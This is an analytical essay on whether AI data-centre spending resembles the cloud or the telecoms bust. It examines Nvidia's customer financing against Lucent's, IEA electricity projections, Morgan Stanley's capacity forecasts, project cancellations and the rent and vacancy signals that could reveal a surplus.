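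Lenders are becoming more selective. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) describes closer scrutiny of risky AI borrowers in particular. Tighter lending is more likely to slow the hyperscalers indirectly, by delaying capacity they planned to rent from weaker companies. It could also limit an overbuild by stopping projects before anyone buys the chips.

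### When suppliers fund their customers

Neoclouds and AI developers also get money from Nvidia, whose chips they use. Burry wrote in late 2025 that "almost all customers are funded by their dealers". Taken literally, that was an exaggeration, because the hyperscalers were buying most of their chips with their own cash. But suppliers also funded customers in the telecoms boom, and the results were bad.

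Lucent, then the largest North American maker of telecoms equipment, committed $8.1 billion in loans to its customers, and its rival Nortel extended $3.1 billion. The loans let young telephone companies buy equipment they could not otherwise afford, so Lucent's sales looked strong even though its customers' finances were weak. Lucent committed $2 billion to one of these customers, WinStar, then refused it a final $90 million. WinStar went bankrupt, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Over 2001 and 2002, Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad customer loans.

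Lost sales hurt Lucent much more than bad loans did. Its annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. The loans had brought orders forward, and customers could not keep ordering at that rate.

Tunguz calculates that Nvidia's direct investments and pledges in 2025 came to $110 billion, or 67 per cent of its yearly revenue, whereas Lucent's loan commitments came to 24 per cent of its own. Most of Nvidia's total was a pledge to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in ten equal stages, as OpenAI built new data centres. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that most of the money would go back to Nvidia.

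The 67 per cent figure is misleading because it compares a pledge covering several years with a single year's revenue. It is also out of date, as Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At that pace, $110 billion is about a quarter of a year's revenue, close to Lucent's share.

Nvidia is also a much stronger company than Lucent was. Lucent generated only $304 million from its operations in its 2000 financial year, while Nvidia generated $15.4 billion in a single quarter of 2025. American regulators charged Lucent with manipulating $1.1 billion of revenue, but Tunguz found no evidence of anything similar at Nvidia. Lucent had lent to indebted companies whose networks were largely empty, whereas Nvidia's largest customers are profitable and report shortages of capacity. Tunguz put these customers' combined operating cash flow at $451 billion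 in 2024, though this is less reassuring now that they spend most of their operating cash flow on data centres.

A supplier that funds its customers' purchases can inflate reported demand without putting much of its own money at risk. If a supplier makes a chip for $30 and lends a customer $100 to buy it, the supplier reports a $70 profit at once. If the customer never repays, the supplier has to write off $100, but its actual loss is only the $30 it spent on making the chip. Buying shares in the customer works similarly, except that the customer has no debt to repay and the supplier gains if the customer succeeds.

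Guarantees are more dangerous. Minevich reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data-centre campus for OpenAI. Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. These promises cost Nvidia little while demand is strong, and they help weaker companies borrow. But if OpenAI stopped paying its rent, Nvidia would have to cover it in cash, with no chip sale to offset the cost, and probably when other customers were also cutting their orders.

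## What each comparison predicts for data-centre demand

Nvidia and the lenders behind the weaker companies will lose money only if demand for data centres falls short. The cloud and telecoms comparisons lead to different expectations about demand, and events over the next few years will test most of them.

| | If AI follows the cloud | If AI follows the telecoms boom |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending | Rises every year, with pauses of a year or two | Stalls while use keeps growing |
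| Rental prices | Fall steadily as chips improve | Fall much faster than the cost of new chips |
| Idle capacity | Fills within a year or two | Takes many years to fill |
| Electricity use | Stays nearly flat | Rises, but less than builders planned for |

The cloud comparison could hold for revenue but not for electricity. The cloud's electricity use stayed nearly flat because servers became more efficient and ran closer to capacity, and AI could succeed commercially without a repeat of those gains.

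### The cloud's own pauses

AWS's revenue has risen every year, but Amazon's quarterly results show two long slowdowns. Growth fell from 49 per cent in early 2018 to 28 per cent at the end of 2020. It recovered to 40 per cent a year later, then dropped to 12 per cent by mid-2023.

Some of the first slowdown was due to size, since a larger business is harder to grow at the same rate. The pause around 2019 is clearer in spending on equipment. Alphabet nearly doubled its capex in 2018, to $25 billion, partly by buying offices. It then cut capex to $23.5 billion in 2019 and about $22 billion in 2020, and did not pass the 2018 figure until 2022. Nvidia's data-centre sales fell by a fifth in two quarters while cloud companies put the chips they already had to use, then reached a new record three quarters later.

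The second pause began when companies that had rushed to the cloud during the pandemic looked for savings. They shut down idle virtual servers and moved work to cheaper ones. The hyperscalers' combined capex fell slightly in 2023 and passed its 2022 level in 2024. Amazon cut its capex by about $10 billion, mainly by spending less on warehouses and delivery.

Revenue growth took much longer to recover than capex. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AWS revenue grew by 37 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in 18 quarters. Growth therefore took about four and a half years to return close to its late-2021 rate, and AI accounted for much of the recovery.

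A similar pause would cost Amazon far more today. AWS has a run rate of $184 billion, and Amazon forecasts growth of more than 40 per cent in 2027. If growth fell to 12 per cent instead, the run rate a year later would be $206 billion rather than $258 billion, and Amazon would already have bought much of the equipment meant to earn the other $52 billion. Longer contracts offer some protection, but only while customers can pay. Jassy said in July that customers usually contract AI capacity for at least five years, Millward reports, whereas many cloud customers in 2022 could stop renting within the hour.

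The first year of a pause would look much like the start of a bust, because growth slows in both. Prices are a better guide to which is happening. Telecoms revenue per route mile fell by more than half in the three years after its peak, even though traffic was growing fast. Cloud providers also cut prices, but use grew faster than prices fell, so revenue kept rising through both pauses.

### Forecasts of soaring electricity use

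People have predicted a surge in data centres' electricity use several times before. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Congress that American data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006, roughly twice as much as in 2000. It projected that they would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if the trend continued. By Berkeley Lab's latest estimate, they still used only 58 TWh in 2014.

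The EPA's report also included scenarios in which better servers and cooling would cut electricity use to less than half of the trend projection. Actual use fell below the trend projection but above the lowest scenario, partly because the 2008 recession reduced server purchases.

Later warnings were less careful. Axios' *Study* describes a widely shared 2019 report that compared watching half an hour of Netflix with driving almost four miles. The French think-tank that made the comparison later corrected it, because it had confused bits with bytes and overstated the data involved eightfold. The 2015 forecast of 1,200 TWh for 2020 was also wrong.

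These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts made by multiplying today's electricity use by the growth in computing, but not to assume that use will stay flat. Masanet warned in 2020 that it might rise sharply, and American data centres' electricity use nearly tripled between 2016 and 2023.

### The International Energy Agency's projection

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has slightly raised its projection of data-centre demand in 2030 with each revision. In April 2025 it projected that data centres worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put demand at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. The newest projection, from the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand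 could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

That number comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges (Evans 2026, *IEA*). Energy policy has only a limited effect on how many AI chips companies buy, so the data-centre figure depends mainly on the agency's assumptions about the industry.

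The table compares the IEA's projections with what would happen if electricity use grew as slowly as it did between 2010 and 2018, or as fast as it did in 2025.

| Starting point | Yearly growth | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 415 TWh in 2024 | 0.7%, as in 2010–2018 | 433 TWh |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 0.7%, as in 2010–2018 | 502 TWh |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 14.4% (IEA, April 2026) | 950 TWh |
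| 485 TWh in 2025 | 15.6% (IEA, November 2026) | about 1,000 TWh |
| 485 TWh in 2025 | 17%, as in 2025 | 1,063 TWh |

The world passed 433 TWh in 2025, five years early. For electricity, then, the cloud comparison has already failed.

AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, even though AI is becoming efficient much faster than the cloud did. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, compared with about 20 per cent a year for the cloud's compute instances. If AI handled every conventional internet search as a simple text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. But people are also giving AI more demanding tasks, such as generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text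 answer.

The agency's April projection is that these data centres will triple their electricity use by 2030, growing by about 25 per cent a year. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 50 per cent, their use would rise more than sevenfold in five years. The IEA expects slower growth largely because of bottlenecks in equipment and power. *The IEA Weighs in*, by a former State Department official who reviewed the agency's 2025 report, points out that the IEA's only significant revision in April was to scale back its near-term "lift-off" case, for the same reason. The projection therefore depends as much on how fast companies can build as on how much computing customers will want.

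The IEA's figures are also hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's central forecast of 649 TWh for the United States alone. Both can be right only if American data centres use about two-thirds of the world total. At least one forecast is probably far off, and a utility should not treat either as precise.

Even a telecoms-style bust would probably not bring data centres' electricity use back down. If their use rose by only half as much as the IEA projects between 2025 and 2030, they would still use about 740 TWh in 2030, over 50 per cent more than in 2025.

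A surplus of chips might not reduce electricity use much, because an owner who has already paid for a chip has a reason to keep it running even at a very low rent. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, uses 12 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it used to rent for $2 an hour, the rent could fall by 90 per cent and still cover the electricity. Investors would lose heavily, but cheap computing would attract new users and electricity demand would stay high.

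### Morgan Stanley's shortage

Builders have a forecast of their own to cite against talk of a surplus. Morgan Stanley estimates that demand for new data-centre capacity will exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028. MacCarthy quotes the bank's worldwide figures, which give the following gaps:

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity demanded | 56 GW | 86 GW |
| New capacity supplied | 51 GW | 68 GW |
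| Gap | 5 GW | 18 GW |
| Fall in demand that would close the gap | 9% | 21% |

The shortage forecast for 2028 is large, but it would disappear if demand were about a fifth lower than forecast. The forecast is for demand for new capacity to rise by 54 per cent in a single year. If it rose by 21 per cent instead, from 56 GW to 68 GW, supply would match it.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone could make that much difference. If their plans made up 40 per cent of the capacity demanded in 2028, directly or through cloud companies, halving those plans would cut total demand by a fifth. Their actual share is unknown, but they account for more than 40 per cent of the largest cloud companies' combined backlog.

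Supply could also fall short of the forecast. In November the bank estimated that about 5 GW of American capacity would open in 2029 instead of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). If the 68 GW supply forecast does not already allow for this delay, the gap in 2028 grows to 23 GW, and demand would have to be 27 per cent below forecast to close it. The bank still expected the major cloud companies to largely keep to their spending plans.

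Morgan Stanley's longer-term forecast suggests that data-centre construction could slow sharply after 2028. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports that the bank expects capacity to grow from 136 GW at the end of 2026 to 316 GW in 2030, an increase of 180 GW. If the longer-term and shorter-term figures measure the same thing, builders will add 119 GW of that in 2027 and 2028, leaving 61 GW for the next two years. Additions would fall from 68 GW in 2028 to about 30 GW a year. Companies that sell chips, turbines and transformers would then face a severe slump, even though the forecast doesn't include a collapse in AI use.

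These forecasts also imply higher electricity use than the IEA's. At the IEA's newest growth rate, data centres' use would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 560 TWh in 2026. If 136 GW of capacity uses that much, 316 GW would use about 1,300 TWh, almost a third more than the agency projects for 2030. Either the bank expects much more building than the IEA does, or many of the new machines will be idle or only partly used.

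### How a shortage can exaggerate demand

The over-ordering that Allon describes for chips also happens with power, and a forecast based on such requests comes out too high.

A developer that wants one 500 MW data centre may apply to four utilities because it doesn't know which can connect it first. The four waiting lists would then show 2,000 MW of demand, and each utility may plan new lines or power stations for the data centre, though only one will supply it. The IEA adds that data centres often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, because they fill up with servers gradually. If this one draws an average of 250 MW after a few years, the waiting lists will have shown eight times its actual use. Utilities can reduce the double counting by charging for applications or requiring proof that the developer controls a site.

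Customers can inflate their orders for computing without filing duplicate applications. A customer that needs 100 servers and expects to receive 80 per cent of its order will ask for 125. A similarly small allowance for shortfalls could produce Morgan Stanley's entire gap. If customers needed only 68 GW of new capacity in 2028 but expected to get 79 per cent of what they asked for, they would request 86 GW. The bank may have corrected for this, so the example does not show that its forecast is wrong.

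Customers also reserve capacity early because they fear being shut out later. Jassy told analysts in July that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking". Some of that demand must reflect real plans, since customers are committing money. But because of the shortage, a customer that would normally have waited until 2028 to sign may sign in 2026. That raises today's backlog without increasing the computing the customer will eventually use.

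A developer can usually drop a duplicate power application cheaply, and the false demand disappears, but a customer that hoards computing under a five-year contract has to keep paying for what it doesn't need. Providers would go on reporting strong revenue for years after the customer's real demand had weakened, until the customer tried to sublet the capacity, renegotiated or went bankrupt.

### What slows construction

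IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks for data centres. Some of these take years to relieve. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027.

Power is the main obstacle in the United States. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that developers there could be 32 GW short by 2028, even after the bank allows for sources such as gas turbines. That is about 34 per cent of the power they need, which implies a total need of roughly 94 GW. Developers can build their own gas plants, but the IEA estimates that a data centre relying on its own gas power has to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and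 sudden swings in load. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so developers who want to avoid waiting for a grid connection have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may be powering data centres by 2030.

Local opposition has grown quickly too. Besides the halts in Texas and New York, MacCarthy reports new limits in Pennsylvania and Oregon. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states by the first quarter of 2026, twice as many as before. But residents do not always win. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

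### Why developers cancel projects

A developer may cancel a data centre for lack of customers, which would support the telecoms comparison. But a developer with plenty of customers may also cancel because it could not get permission or power, and that would prolong the shortage.

Most published counts of cancellations concern local opposition. The news site Heatmap found that such opposition ended two American projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that the 25 would have needed at least 4.7 GW. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the year's cancellations had passed $260 billion by early October 2026, and also attributes them to local opposition.

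Other counts differ widely because they include different things. Fortune cites 48 projects worth $156 billion that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025, almost twice as many as Heatmap recorded as cancelled. Stan reports 75 projects worth $130 billion blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimated $64 billion of halted investment for the third quarter. Adding these sums together or subtracting them from future supply would be misleading, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer may move a cancelled one to another county.

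They are also small beside the plans that remain. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $260 billion equals about 9 per cent of that. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* mentions $160 billion of planned starts in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. Many of these projects may never be built, though. Christian (2026) reports in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* that analysts at the research firm Bernstein think only about 35 per cent of planned data centres are feasible.

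Christian, drawing on a Financial Times report, says 47 large projects had fallen through by late October. He blames high interest rates and nervous bond investors as well as local opposition. Financing problems are the hardest to interpret. Lenders may refuse a good project because they have already lent too much to the industry, or because they doubt that the tenant will need the space or be able to pay. In the second case, weak expected demand has caused the cancellation, even if the developer blames interest rates.

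What happens after a project is cancelled is often more informative than the developer's explanation. If opponents or a shortage of power stopped the project, the tenant still needs computing and will look for it elsewhere, pushing up rents at nearby data centres. If demand was weak, developers will start to abandon sites that already have permits, power and finance, and rents will fall. In early 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped about 2 GW of planned leases and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Demand from other companies was still enough to replace Microsoft's. The telecoms comparison would look much stronger if a company dropped that much capacity and nobody took it over.

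### Which measurements will settle it, and when

Rental prices should give the earliest warning of a surplus, but the rent on an old chip is a poor measure of demand. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same price, the rent on the old one should fall by about half even in a healthy market. The rent on the newest chips, compared with what they cost to buy, is a better measure. Jassy says AWS's servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years, so $100 of equipment earns more than $33 a year after running costs. If new equipment earned only $20 a year, it would take five years to break even, about as long as Amazon expects it to last. A fall of that size in earnings from new contracts would point to a surplus.

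This test will be most informative in 2028. Jassy expects demand to exceed AWS's capacity throughout 2027, and the memory shortage will probably last as long, so high rents before 2028 would be weak evidence for either view. Rents on new chips should hold up in 2028, despite 68 GW of new supply, if Morgan Stanley is right about that year, but fall if MacCarthy is right that the shortage is temporary. A fall in 2027, while memory was still scarce, would be even stronger evidence for his view.

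Utilisation is harder to interpret, because a provider can count a server as sold while the customer leaves it idle. Providers rarely publish how many servers they have sold or how many are in use, but utilities know how much electricity each data centre has reserved and how much it draws. A new data centre will draw little while it fills up, but if it still draws only a quarter of its reserved power after three years, it has far more capacity than its customers need. The large group of data centres opening in 2027 can be checked this way in 2030.

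Vacancy, the share of finished space without a tenant, is easier to find because property firms survey it. The surveys mainly cover buildings that developers lease out, so they miss empty halls in data centres that the hyperscalers own. Vacancy also excludes space that a tenant has leased but not filled. In a downturn, tenants would probably try to sublet before landlords reported empty buildings, so sublet space is the earlier sign. A rise in vacancy in places such as northern Virginia, where power is scarce and tenants have been waiting, would be hard to explain without weaker demand, but a rise confined to remote sites with poor power supplies would be weak evidence about AI.

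Contract renewals are the most direct but slowest test of whether customers still want the computing once they are free to leave. A five-year contract that began in 2025 runs until 2030, though many of Microsoft's customers will decide by early 2029, judging by the 2.3-year average duration of its backlog. If customers leave or insist on much lower prices, the first companies to be hurt will probably be neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which have long leases and little other income, and the last will probably be Amazon.
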